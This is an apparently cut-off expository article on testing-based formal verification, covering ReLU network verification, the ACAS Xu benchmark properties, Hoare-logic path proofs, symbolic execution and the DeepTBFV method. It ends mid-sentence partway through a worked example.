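# Testing-based formal verification of neural networks

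## What does it mean to verify a neural network?

Testing-based formal verification is a software-engineering method that combines two ways of checking a program. Testing runs the program on selected inputs and compares each result with the expected one. Formal verification uses logic and mathematics to prove that the program gives correct results for every input it has to handle. Since 2022, a group at Hiroshima University has been extending the method to neural networks. A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers that training has adjusted, and an engineer can learn almost nothing about what the network will do by reading them.

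The demand for proofs comes mainly from applications where an error can kill people. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) describe how the certification standard for aircraft software began to allow formal methods in the 2010s, and how little comparable research then existed for machine-learned software. The field has grown since, and thirteen tools took part in its 2026 annual competition.

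### Feed-forward networks

A feed-forward network consists of layers of neurons. Values enter at the input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers and leave at the output layer, without ever flowing back. A hidden neuron multiplies each value from the preceding layer by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. The resulting sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies an activation function σ to it and passes the result on. For a whole layer i, with weight matrix Wᵢ and bias vector bᵢ, this reads

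vᵢ = σ(Wᵢ vᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

The output layer usually leaves out σ. After training, the weights and biases are fixed, so the network is a mathematical function N from input vectors to output vectors.

A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is active when its pre-activation is positive, in which case it passes the value on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. (Some networks use smooth activation functions such as sigmoid or tanh, which have no such on-off switch.)

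A small example can be worked by hand. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, two hidden ReLU neurons h₁ and h₂, and one output y:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ + h₂

For the input (0.6, 0.9), the first pre-activation is −0.3, so the first neuron is inactive and h₁ = 0. The second pre-activation is 0.5, so h₂ = 0.5 and the output is 0.5. For the input (0.8, 0.3), the pre-activations are 0.5 and 0.1, so both neurons are active and the output is 0.6.

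### The verification problem

A specification for a network has a precondition P, which admissible inputs satisfy, and a postcondition Q, which the outputs must then satisfy. The verification problem is to decide whether

for every input x: if P(x) holds, then Q(N(x)) holds.

In practice, verification programs look for a counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). If no such input exists, the property holds. The property that researchers study most is local robustness, which requires every input within a small distance of a given example to receive the same label as the example.

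Suppose the specification for the small network is that y ≤ 0.9 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The two inputs worked out above, (0.6, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.3), both pass, but this doesn't establish that any other point in the square does. The input (1, 0) gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and y = 1, which violates the specification. Because the specification covers every input in the square, this one failure is enough to show that the network does not meet it. The inputs that fail make up 5.25% of the square, so twenty tests drawn uniformly at random would all pass about a third of the time.

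A failed test is also easy for someone else to check by rerunning the network on the same input. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that when two tools in the annual competition disagree, the one that reports a violation has to prove it with a counterexample. The counterexample must meet the input conditions exactly, and the organisers recompute the output themselves. There is no equally easy way to check a claim that no counterexample exists, and the organisers name machine-checkable proofs of such claims as a longer-term goal.

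### Verifiers, soundness and completeness

Now weaken the postcondition to y ≤ 1. No test will ever fail, but no number of passed tests proves the property either. A proof has to cover the whole square, and for two ReLU neurons four cases suffice:

- Both neurons inactive: y = 0.
- Only the first active: y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- Only the second active: y = x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is at most 1.
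- Both active: y = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1.

Every input falls under one of the cases, so the property holds.

Bounding each neuron separately takes less computation. Each pre-activation lies between −1 and 1, so each hidden neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct, but it ignores that h₁ reaches 1 only at (1, 0) and h₂ only at (1, 1), so it is too loose to establish y ≤ 1 and the method must return "unknown".

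A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a set, or to find a counterexample. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves a true property or finds a counterexample to a false one. The interval calculation is sound but incomplete, while the case analysis is sound and complete. Users set a time limit, so even a complete verifier can time out, and a timeout is not evidence for or against the property.

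A proof is worth having only if the tool that produced it is sound, and real tools are sound only with qualifications. Urban and Miné point out that a tool may be sound for an idealised version of the program, for example one that computes with real numbers where the actual program rounds. Tools also contain bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and subtracts 150 for an incorrect one, yet in 2026 eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94 such answers.

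### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of the research on verification, including the work at Hiroshima, uses the same set of networks, which are prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about the memory of certified aircraft hardware. They then explored neural networks as a replacement, and the prototypes take up less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used them to evaluate a new verifier of the same name. An earlier certification effort had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to prove that a network has no faulty behaviour between the simulated points.

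There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and five outputs. The inputs are the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds v_own and v_int. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

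Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. In words, the third, φ₃, is that if the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the formula is:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then y_COC > min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR).

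Here y_COC is the score for "clear of conflict" and the other four scores are for the turns. A relative heading near π means the aircraft fly in opposite directions. The precondition restricts each input to its own interval, so the allowed inputs form a five-dimensional box.

| Property | Required behaviour | Networks | Reluplex result, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts |
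| φ₂ | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the highest score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| φ₃ | Intruder ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved |
| φ₄ | Intruder ahead, flying away but slower: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved |
| φ₅ | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved |
| φ₆ | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |
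| φ₇ | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout |
| φ₈ | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted |
| φ₉ | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved |
| φ₁₀ | Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |

Reluplex found counterexamples to two properties. The counterexample to φ₈ was an input on which the network's output differed from the lookup table's, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it. The counterexamples to φ₂ were acceptable behaviour, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. A counterexample disproves the property as written, but an engineer still has to decide whether to change the network or the property. Reluplex computes in floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against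 rounding error do not guarantee that its proofs are sound.

The φ₃ proofs took almost eight hours in total, and φ₆ alone took fifty. Nine years later, Ladner and colleagues set a limit of 116 seconds per instance on a slightly larger collection of 186, with φ₁ to φ₄ now applied to all 45 networks. Three tools solved every instance, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47.

### How hard the problem is

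Katz and colleagues also argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Their argument translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three terms q₁, q₂, q₃ that are variables or negated variables, and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes a negation as 1 − x and a clause as

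1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if none is. The output adds up the clauses, so for n clauses it reaches n only when all of them are true. A fast method for deciding whether the output can reach n would therefore be a fast method for 3-SAT.

The delicate step is to stop the inputs from taking values such as 0.5. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the original construction did not do this. They replaced the faulty part with the expression ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. They also repaired a gap in the other half of the proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer.

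NP-hardness means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance of a problem in time polynomial in the instance's size. A particular network may still be feasible to verify. Splitting each of the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network into an active and an inactive case could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, roughly 10⁹⁰. But Reluplex proved φ₃ on 42 networks with 52,080 splits in total. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about a tenth of the neurons, the derived bounds fixed all the others as active or inactive.

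No simple feature marks a network as easy to verify. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for networks with one input and four neurons per layer, provided the number of layers can grow. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that simple enumeration has essentially the best possible running time as a function of the number of inputs. Size is also a poor guide, because difficulty depends as much on the property and the trained weights as on the number of neurons. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties concern changes to a single pixel. On six other image classifiers, the same tool left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions unanswered after 1,000 seconds each.

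A test takes little computation but covers only a single input, while a proof covers a whole set of inputs but takes an amount of computation that is hard to predict. *Research on Enhancing the Reliability of Neural Network-Based Systems* (Liu, 2023), a doctoral thesis from the Hiroshima group, starts from this contrast and adapts a method from ordinary software, where a test can reveal one path through a program and a proof can then cover that path. In a neural network, a test reveals which neurons are active. The method aims to use tests to find which parts of a program or network matter under a given precondition, and then to prove something about those parts alone.

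## How does testing-based formal verification work on ordinary programs?

Testing-based formal verification (TBFV) builds on an older software testing method, in which testers divide the possible inputs into classes that the program is expected to handle the same way, then run one test from each class. The weakness of this method is that the program may not handle every input in a class the same way, so TBFV tries to prove that it does.

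### When one test can stand for many

Weyuker and Ostrand (1980) introduced revealing subdomains in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*. A subdomain is a set of inputs, and it is revealing if the program either handles all of them correctly or fails on all of them. If revealing subdomains covered every admissible input, one passed test in each would prove the program correct. But according to course notes from dilvanlab, they are very hard to obtain in practice. To show that a subdomain is revealing, an engineer has to know how the program behaves on all of it, which is what the test was meant to find out.

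Richardson and Clarke's *Partition Analysis* (1985) combined testing and verification almost three decades before TBFV. The method compares a procedure with its specification and uses the comparison to divide the inputs into subdomains. In Richardson's earlier account, the specification treats all inputs in a subdomain uniformly, and so does the implementation. The engineer then uses what is known about each subdomain to choose test data and to check that the program agrees with the specification.

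However, a program can process all inputs in the same way and still be correct on only some of them. For example, if the specification requires 2n and the program computes n², its answer is right for n = 2 but wrong for n = 3.

Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, wrote the missing assumption down. Their uniformity hypothesis is that if a program satisfies a property for one value in a class, it satisfies the property for every value in the class. They concede that this is a strong hypothesis and may seem unreasonable at first, but testers often make it without saying so. In their theory, passed tests establish correctness only together with such hypotheses:

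hypotheses + success of the tests ⇒ correctness.

Stronger hypotheses about the program allow fewer tests. The number needed ranges from every possible test, usually infinitely many, under the weakest hypothesis to none under the hypothesis that the program is correct.

The choice of classes matters too. For example, a function might check whether a list of numbers is sorted. A list that begins with N₁ and N₂ is sorted if N₁ ≤ N₂ and the list from N₂ onwards is also sorted. Each of these conditions can be true or false, which gives four classes. A tester who assumed uniformity over all lists might choose (5, 3) and (4, 2, 6). In both, the first condition is false and the second is true, so three of the four classes go untested. Bernot and colleagues built a tool that derives the classes from the specification automatically.

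Even with well-chosen classes, the hypothesis is still an assumption. The extended abstract *Formal Methods for Software Testing* notes that stating it explicitly gives some guidance on which complementary proofs to attempt.

### Why prove a path and not the whole program?

The usual system for such proofs is Hoare logic. Its basic statement is the Hoare triple {p} S {q}, which means if condition p holds before the program S runs, condition q holds afterwards. The rules work automatically only on programs without loops, as *On Scaling Data-Driven Loop Invariant Inference* (2019) explains. For a loop, someone has to supply an invariant, a condition that remains true through every pass.

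*Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026) gives a small example. A program starts with x = 0 and y = 100, then repeatedly adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y until y ≤ 0. The aim is to prove that x > y at the end. A suitable invariant is 5x + 3y = 300:

- It holds at the start, because 0 + 300 = 300.
- Each pass preserves it, because 5x grows by 15 and 3y shrinks by 15.
- When the loop stops, y ≤ 0, so 5x ≥ 300. Hence x is at least 60 and greater than y.

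This invariant is easy to check, but it isn't written in the program. Shaoying Liu proposed TBFV in 2012 in *Utilizing Hoare Logic to Strengthen Testing for Error Detection in Programs*. Liu argued that developers rarely prove realistic programs correct, partly because invariants are hard to derive.

TBFV avoids them by proving individual paths correct rather than the whole program. A path is the finite sequence of decisions and assignments in one finished run, even if the program contains loops. TBFV runs the program on a test, records the path and proves it correct with respect to the relevant part of the specification.

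### Functional scenarios

To find the relevant part, TBFV first rewrites the postcondition as a list of alternatives:

S_post ≡ (C₁ ∧ D₁) ∨ (C₂ ∧ D₂) ∨ … ∨ (Cₙ ∧ Dₙ).

Each Cᵢ is a guard condition and mentions only inputs. Each Dᵢ is a defining condition, which states what the output must be when the guard holds. Adding the precondition S_pre gives the functional scenario S_pre ∧ Cᵢ ∧ Dᵢ, and the complete list of scenarios is the functional scenario form of the specification. The part without outputs, S_pre ∧ Cᵢ, is the test condition. Any input that satisfies it can be used to test scenario i.

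The specification also has to be well-formed, which involves two requirements:

- No two guards hold at once: Cᵢ ∧ Cⱼ is false whenever i ≠ j.
- The guards leave no gap: S_pre ⇒ C₁ ∨ C₂ ∨ … ∨ Cₙ.

Every admissible input then belongs to exactly one scenario, and an engineer can deal with the scenarios one at a time.

Liu's example comes from a case study of a fare-card system for commuter trains in Tokyo. The operation ChildFareDiscount takes a passenger's age a and the normal fare n, and returns the actual fare f. The precondition is a > 0 and n > 1. Passengers over 12 pay the normal fare and the others pay half, which gives two scenarios:

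1. a > 0 and n > 1 and a > 12 and f = n
2. a > 0 and n > 1 and a ≤ 12 and f = n − 0.5n

A third scenario permits any behaviour when the precondition is false. The guards a > 12 and a ≤ 12 are well-formed because every age satisfies exactly one of them. If both included age 12, either fare would be acceptable for a twelve-year-old, and if neither included it, no fare would be acceptable.

The program that implements the operation contains a deliberate fault in the child's fare:

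```
if (a > 0 && n > 1) {
    if (a > 12) f := n;
    else f := n**2 - n - 0.5*n;
    return f;
} else print an error message
```

For the second scenario, Liu chooses the test a = 5, n = 2. The program returns 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, and the specification requires 2 − 1 = 1, so the test passes. The scenario is therefore not a revealing subdomain for this program, and a tester relying on the uniformity hypothesis would accept the faulty code.

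### From the tested path to a proof

The test followed a path with four steps: the decision that a > 0 and n > 1, the decision that a ≤ 12, the assignment to f, and the return. TBFV now forms the path triple

{S_pre} p {Cᵢ ∧ Dᵢ},

a Hoare triple in which the single path p stands where the whole program would normally be. The proof works backwards through the path, from the required result to a condition on the inputs. It relies on Hoare's axiom for assignment:

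{Q(E/x)} x := E {Q}.

Here Q(E/x) is the condition Q with x replaced by the expression E. For Q to be true of x after x is assigned the value of E, Q must be true of E beforehand. For example, x > 5 holds after x := y + 1 exactly when y + 1 > 5 held before it. Liu adds a second axiom, {Q} S {Q}, for decisions, return statements and printing, on the grounds that none of them changes a variable.

The table follows the child's path from its last step to its first.

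| Step | Condition required before the step |
|---|---|
| Return f | a ≤ 12 and f = n − 0.5n |
| f := n² − n − 0.5n | a ≤ 12 and n² − n − 0.5n = n − 0.5n |
| Decision a ≤ 12 | the same |
| Decision a > 0 and n > 1 | the same |

The last line is the derived condition, p_pre. According to the 2012 criterion, the path contains no error if the precondition implies p_pre, and contains an error otherwise. In this case the implication is

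a > 0 and n > 1 ⇒ a ≤ 12 and n² − n − 0.5n = n − 0.5n.

Liu refutes it with a = 5 and n = 8. The code computes 64 − 8 − 4 = 52, but the correct fare is 4.

The example illustrates the mechanics well but says little about how much a proof adds to testing. The equation in the derived condition simplifies to n² = 2n, whose only solutions are 0 and 2. The first test therefore used the only admissible fare at which the faulty code gives the right answer, and a second test with any other fare would also have exposed the fault. (The example also declares all the variables as integers, so strictly speaking no program can charge half of an odd fare. The proof ignores this and treats the arithmetic as exact.)

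### Correct code fails the 2012 criterion

Now replace the faulty assignment with the correct one, f := n − 0.5n. The equation in the derived condition becomes trivially true, and what remains is a ≤ 12. The criterion then asks whether

a > 0 and n > 1 ⇒ a ≤ 12.

This is false for a passenger aged 30, so correct code fails the criterion. That case is irrelevant because the program never takes this path for a passenger of that age.

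The criterion rejects every path for any well-formed specification in which at least two scenarios can occur, not just in this example. A guard depends only on the initial values of inputs, so backward substitution leaves it unchanged and it always appears in the derived condition. The precondition would then have to imply the guard by itself, which is impossible whenever some admissible input belongs to another scenario.

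The cause is the axiom for decisions, {Q} S {Q}. A run passes the decision a ≤ 12 only if a ≤ 12 is true, but the axiom discards this information. A path that meets the criterion is still correct, but a failed implication does not show that the path contains an error.

Later versions restrict the inputs that the proof has to consider. Fukuoka (2019), in *Development of The Supporting Tool for Testing-Based Formal Verification*, noted that only inputs that could take the path matter, and required the derived condition to hold only for inputs that satisfy the test condition. This adds the guard to the left-hand side of the implication, which allows the corrected fare program to pass verification.

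The guard alone is not always enough for the proof, because one scenario can be spread over several paths. Suppose the specification requires y ≥ 0 and y² = x² for every number x, and the program sets y to x when x ≥ 0 and to −x otherwise. The only scenario covers all numbers. The path with y := x is correct for the inputs that reach it, but its derived condition, x ≥ 0, fails for negative x. The proof therefore also needs the path condition, which is the conjunction of all the decisions a run must satisfy to follow the path.

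### Symbolic execution

*TBFV-SE* (Wang and Liu, 2018) added symbolic execution to the method. Symbolic execution works forwards along a path. It replaces the concrete inputs with symbols, expresses every later value in terms of those symbols, and collects the decisions along the way, which together form the path condition. *Testing-Based Formal Verification on Software Programs* (Liu and Liu, 2023) treats Hoare logic and symbolic execution as the two available tools for proving a path correct.

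Rong Wang developed the approach further in a doctoral thesis, *Researches on Automatic Techniques for Specification-Based Testing and Fault Localization* (2022). The program runs on a concrete test, which determines the branches, while a parallel record keeps the symbolic expressions. For the child's fare the record has two parts:

- Path condition: a > 0 and n > 1 and a ≤ 12
- Final state: f = n² − n − 0.5n

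Write Tᵢ for the test condition S_pre ∧ Cᵢ. In Wang's theorem, a path is correct if there is exactly one scenario i such that

(S_pre ∧ Path ⇒ Tᵢ) and (Tᵢ ∧ Path ∧ State ⇒ Dᵢ).

The first part requires every admissible input on the path to belong to scenario i, and the second requires the path's result to satisfy that scenario's defining condition. The faulty fare program meets the first part but fails the second at n = 8. The corrected program meets both.

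The first part is meant to catch misplaced branches. In one of Wang's examples, a function must return 2q when q > 0 and −q otherwise, but its code mistakenly tests q > 2. The tests q = 3 and q = −1 both pass. However, the condition for the second path is q ≤ 2, which implies neither q > 0 nor q ≤ 0, so the theorem fails. The code is indeed wrong for q = 1, where it returns −1 instead of 2.

But this part of the theorem is also too strict. Another specification in the thesis asks for the absolute value of x, with one scenario for x ≥ 0 and one for x < 0. A program that computes the larger of x and −x in a single step is correct and has only one path, but that path serves both scenarios and Wang's theorem rejects it. Checking each scenario separately avoids the false alarm. For every i, the condition to prove is

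S_pre ∧ Cᵢ ∧ Path ∧ State ⇒ Dᵢ.

This accepts the absolute-value program and still detects the misplaced branch, because in the scenario q > 0, q = 1 satisfies the left-hand side but violates the right-hand side.

### When tests replace the proof

Mechanical substitution is enough to derive the implication, but proving it may be hard. Liu gives full automation the highest priority and therefore allows more tests to replace the final proof. The tester generates sample values and looks for a case that makes the left-hand side true and the right-hand side false. Liu adds that anyone who prioritizes assurance must carry out the formal proof.

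Sampling the derived condition instead of proving it removes what distinguishes TBFV from testing. Evaluating the condition at a = 5 and n = 8 means computing 52 and comparing it with 4, and running the program on the same input would give the same comparison. When sampling finds no failure, Liu leaves the verdict to engineering judgement. In a 2021 talk, *Testing-Based Formal Verification for Software Quality Assurance and Cost Reduction*, Liu promised "the correctness or high reliability of programs", but only a completed proof can justify the claim of correctness.

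To check an implication X ⇒ Y, Wang first uses Z3, an automatic solver from Microsoft Research, to determine whether X and not-Y can both be true. The implication is false if they can and proved if they cannot. Wang turns to testing by sampling only when Z3 cannot decide, and considers the solver powerful enough for almost all of the classic cases.

### What happens to loops

A recorded path contains a fixed number of passes through each loop, so its proof needs no invariant, but the proof covers only runs with the same number of passes. Suppose y in the earlier example starts at an integer input Y > 0 instead of always at 100. The invariant 5x + 3y = 3Y proves the result for every such Y. A test with Y = 100 goes through the loop twenty times, so a proof about that path covers only Y from 96 to 100.

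In some programs, a path covers even fewer inputs. Fukuoka tried an early TBFV tool on a Java method that decides whether a non-negative integer x is even. The method subtracts 2 until x is at most 1, then checks whether 0 is left. The test x = 8 goes through the loop four times, and the tool derives the condition that x − 8 must be even. After some automatic tests at boundary values, Fukuoka completes the proof by hand, writing an even number as 2m and noting that 2m − 8 = 2(m − 4) is also even. The algebra holds for all even numbers, but other even inputs follow different paths; 10, for example, needs five passes. Only x = 8 reaches 0 after exactly four passes, so the proof certifies the program only for the input that had already passed the test.

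TBFV handles the many resulting paths by selecting representatives. Liu treats a loop as an if-then-else statement and requires tests that run its body at least once and make the loop terminate. Wang defines a more precise criterion, branch sequence coverage, which records the outcome of each decision only the first time it occurs on a path and treats paths with the same record as equivalent. The number of records is finite even when the number of paths is infinite. In one of Wang's examples, a program with nested loops and four decision points has five possible records, so five tests suffice. Two tests would be enough for ordinary branch coverage, which requires each decision to come out both true and false at some point.

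Branch sequence coverage reaches every path of a program without loops. If the program has loops, the proofs cover only the representative paths, and any conclusion about other numbers of passes through a loop depends on another uniformity hypothesis, this one about paths.

### Libraries and tools

When a program calls a method whose source is available, Liu inserts the path that the test followed inside the method into the main path and continues the substitution. Library operations need their own axioms, and Ai Liu and Shaoying Liu wrote these for the most common operations of Java's Vector, ArrayList and LinkedList classes in *Enhancing the Capability of Testing-Based Formal Verification by Handling Operations in Software Packages* (2023). They identified two obstacles to wider use. Their automatic checking requires the program to keep its specification's variable names, which programmers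 may not do, and their approach had no supporting tool.

Fukuoka's 2019 tool handled only three basic data types and left the final proof to the user. *TBFV4J* (2025), a tool demonstration at the software-testing conference ISSTA, automates more of the work. The user supplies one functional scenario and the Java code, and the tool tests and verifies the code.

Most of the evidence for TBFV on ordinary programs comes from demonstrations. Liu's 2012 evaluation was a case study, and Liu left a controlled comparison with other testing and verification methods for future work. Fukuoka evaluated the tool on the even-number method, and the work on Java libraries used examples and small experiments. These show that the technique can work, but not how often it finds faults that ordinary testing would miss, or how well it handles large programs.

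### The guarantee

Suppose a test has followed path p, and a sound prover has established S_pre ∧ Cᵢ ∧ Path ∧ State ⇒ Dᵢ for that path. Then the program stops with an output that satisfies Dᵢ for every input that satisfies the precondition and guard Cᵢ and makes the program follow p. The test alone could not show this, and the result requires no uniformity hypothesis for the inputs on the path. It assumes that the axioms match how the real programming language behaves, including its arithmetic.

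Correctness of the whole program needs one more step. The proved paths must together cover all admissible inputs:

S_pre ⇒ Path₁ ∨ Path₂ ∨ … ∨ Pathₘ.

The corrected fare program needs only two tests, one with an adult and one with a child. Each test follows a different path, one for ages above 12 and one for the rest, so proving both paths correct proves the program correct for every input that meets the precondition.

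One test per scenario doesn't always achieve this. If a programmer adds a branch that charges nothing when the normal fare is exactly 500, tests with a fare of 2 will miss it. The proofs of the two tested paths remain valid, because their path conditions now exclude a fare of 500, but the program is wrong. Test generation therefore matters as much as the proof. The Hiroshima group has a separate technique, the Vibration method, that aims to generate tests from the specification that reach all the representative paths. Saiki (2023) built a tool for it in *Research on the Vibration Testing Method and a Tool to Support it*. When the number of passes through a loop can grow without limit as the input grows, no finite set of paths can meet the coverage condition, so a proof for all inputs again requires an invariant or another argument about the whole loop.

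## What can a single test prove about a ReLU network?

A test of an ordinary program follows one path, and TBFV then tries to prove that path correct for every input that follows it. The same idea applies to a ReLU network, because a network is also a program with decisions in it. Huang, in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides, writes out the code for a single neuron. Slightly simplified, it reads:

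```
u := b;
for each input v[h]:  u := u + w[h] * v[h];
v := 0;
if (u > 0) v := u;
```

Here u is the neuron's pre-activation, v is its output, and the if-statement implements the ReLU. An activation pattern specifies which ReLU neurons are active for a given input. This determines the outcome of every if-statement, so each activation pattern corresponds to one path through the program.

As in other programs, some combinations of decisions can never occur. In *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, Böing, Howar and colleagues (2022) give the example of two neurons that receive the same input i, one with weight w and the other with weight −w. At most one can be active for any given i, so no input follows the path on which both are active.

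### The region around a test

Suppose a test has run and its activation pattern is known. For each hidden layer i, let Λᵢ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. For any input with the same pattern, applying ReLU amounts to multiplying by these ones and zeros:

vᵢ = Λᵢ(Wᵢvᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

With Λᵢ fixed, nothing non-linear remains. Each layer can be substituted into the next, which turns every pre-activation into an affine function of the network's input x, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, do this with a recursion. In the notation used here, the pre-activations of layer i are Aᵢx + cᵢ, where

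- A₁ = W₁ and c₁ = b₁
- Aᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ₊₁ΛᵢAᵢ and cᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ₊₁Λᵢcᵢ + bᵢ₊₁.

The output layer L has no ReLU, so the network's output is N(x) = A_L x + c_L.

This formula is valid only for inputs that share the test's pattern. Each hidden neuron j in layer i contributes one inequality to that condition:

- (Aᵢx + cᵢ)ⱼ > 0 if the test activated the neuron
- (Aᵢx + cᵢ)ⱼ ≤ 0 if it did not.

The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form the test's linear region R. Each inequality keeps the points on one side of a flat boundary, so R is convex with flat sides. In symbolic execution terms, the inequalities are the path condition and the affine function is the final state.

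The small network from the beginning has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ + h₂. The test (0.8, 0.3) activates both hidden neurons. Its region within the unit square is the triangle where x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1. This triangle takes up a quarter of the square, and on it y = 2x₁ − 1.

### Deciding the property on one region

A network satisfies a specification with precondition P and postcondition Q on the region R exactly when no input x meets all three of these conditions at once:

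P(x) ∧ x ∈ R ∧ ¬Q(A_L x + c_L).

If P and Q consist of linear inequalities, linear programming can decide this. It maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, or determines that no point satisfies them, and can do so in polynomial time. If no point satisfies the three conditions, the property holds for every admissible input in R. If some point does, it is a counterexample, because the affine function equals the network exactly on R.

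In the small network, violating the postcondition y ≤ 1 would require 2x₁ − 1 > 1, and therefore x₁ > 1, but no point in the square satisfies this. One test and one linear program thus prove the property for a quarter of all admissible inputs. Three more tests, one in each remaining region, would complete the proof.

With the stricter postcondition y ≤ 0.9, the test still passes, but checking the region around it exposes a fault. The output 2x₁ − 1 exceeds 0.9 when x₁ > 0.95, so the solver can return (1, 0.5), where y = 1.

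The number of linear programs depends on the form of the postcondition. The ACAS Xu property φ₃ fails if the score for "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to all four other scores. These four inequalities must hold together, so one linear program is enough. It has five unknowns, 300 inequalities for the neurons and a few more for the precondition. Property φ₉ requires "strong left" to have the lowest score. It fails if any of the other four scores is at least as low, so checking it takes four linear programs, one for each of those scores.

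Linear programming solvers do not accept strict inequalities such as z > 0. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, point out that z ≥ 0 can safely replace z > 0 in the description of the region. A neuron whose pre-activation is exactly 0 outputs 0 whether it counts as active or inactive.

Xu and colleagues found that checking one region is sometimes enough to find a fault. They checked φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄ on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, starting from one region and moving on to others. For every network that violated φ₃ or φ₄, they found a counterexample in the first region. This sample is small, because Reluplex had already proved each of these two properties on 42 of the networks. For φ₂, they had to search up to 10,000 regions to find counterexamples for most of the violating networks. They also tested a classifier of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change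 by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many counterexamples were in the same region as the original image, but they found others only after searching more than 10,000 regions.

### DeepTBFV

So far the precondition has been given, but for many networks nobody can write one. An image classifier should answer "cat" when the picture shows a cat, but there is no known formula over pixels that defines such pictures. Describing the expected outputs is much easier. Liu, Liu and Liu (2023) therefore proposed DeepTBFV in *Testing-based formal verification for ReLU-based neural networks*. The method starts from a postcondition and derives a precondition for one path. They intend the result both for verification and as an explanation of the network's behaviour.

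Haiyi Liu's doctoral thesis describes the method in these steps:

1. Run the network on a test of interest.
2. Record which hidden neurons are active.
3. Write one inequality for each hidden neuron, as above.
4. Choose a postcondition, usually a lower and an upper bound for each output.
5. Substitute backwards through the layers until every inequality mentions only the network's inputs.

The last step uses Hoare's assignment axiom, as TBFV does for ordinary programs. For decisions, the thesis uses the axiom {S ∧ Q} S {Q}. Its precondition keeps S, the condition under which a run passes the decision, and so avoids the defect of the 2012 criterion.

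The thesis defines a neuron as active if its output exceeds a threshold θ, but the inequalities in step 3 compare the neuron's value with 0. They describe the path correctly only if θ = 0.

### A worked example

The example in the thesis has two inputs, three hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases:

- h₁ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- y₁ = h₁ − h₂ + h₃
- y₂ = h₁ + 2h₂ + 0.5h₃

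For the test (1, 2), the pre-activations are 3, 0 and 3. The first and third neurons are active, the second is inactive, and the outputs are y₁ = 6 and y₂ = 4.5. Haiyi Liu chooses the postcondition 5 < y₁ < 7 and 3 < y₂ < 5, which these outputs satisfy.

On the test's region h₂ is 0, so the outputs simplify to

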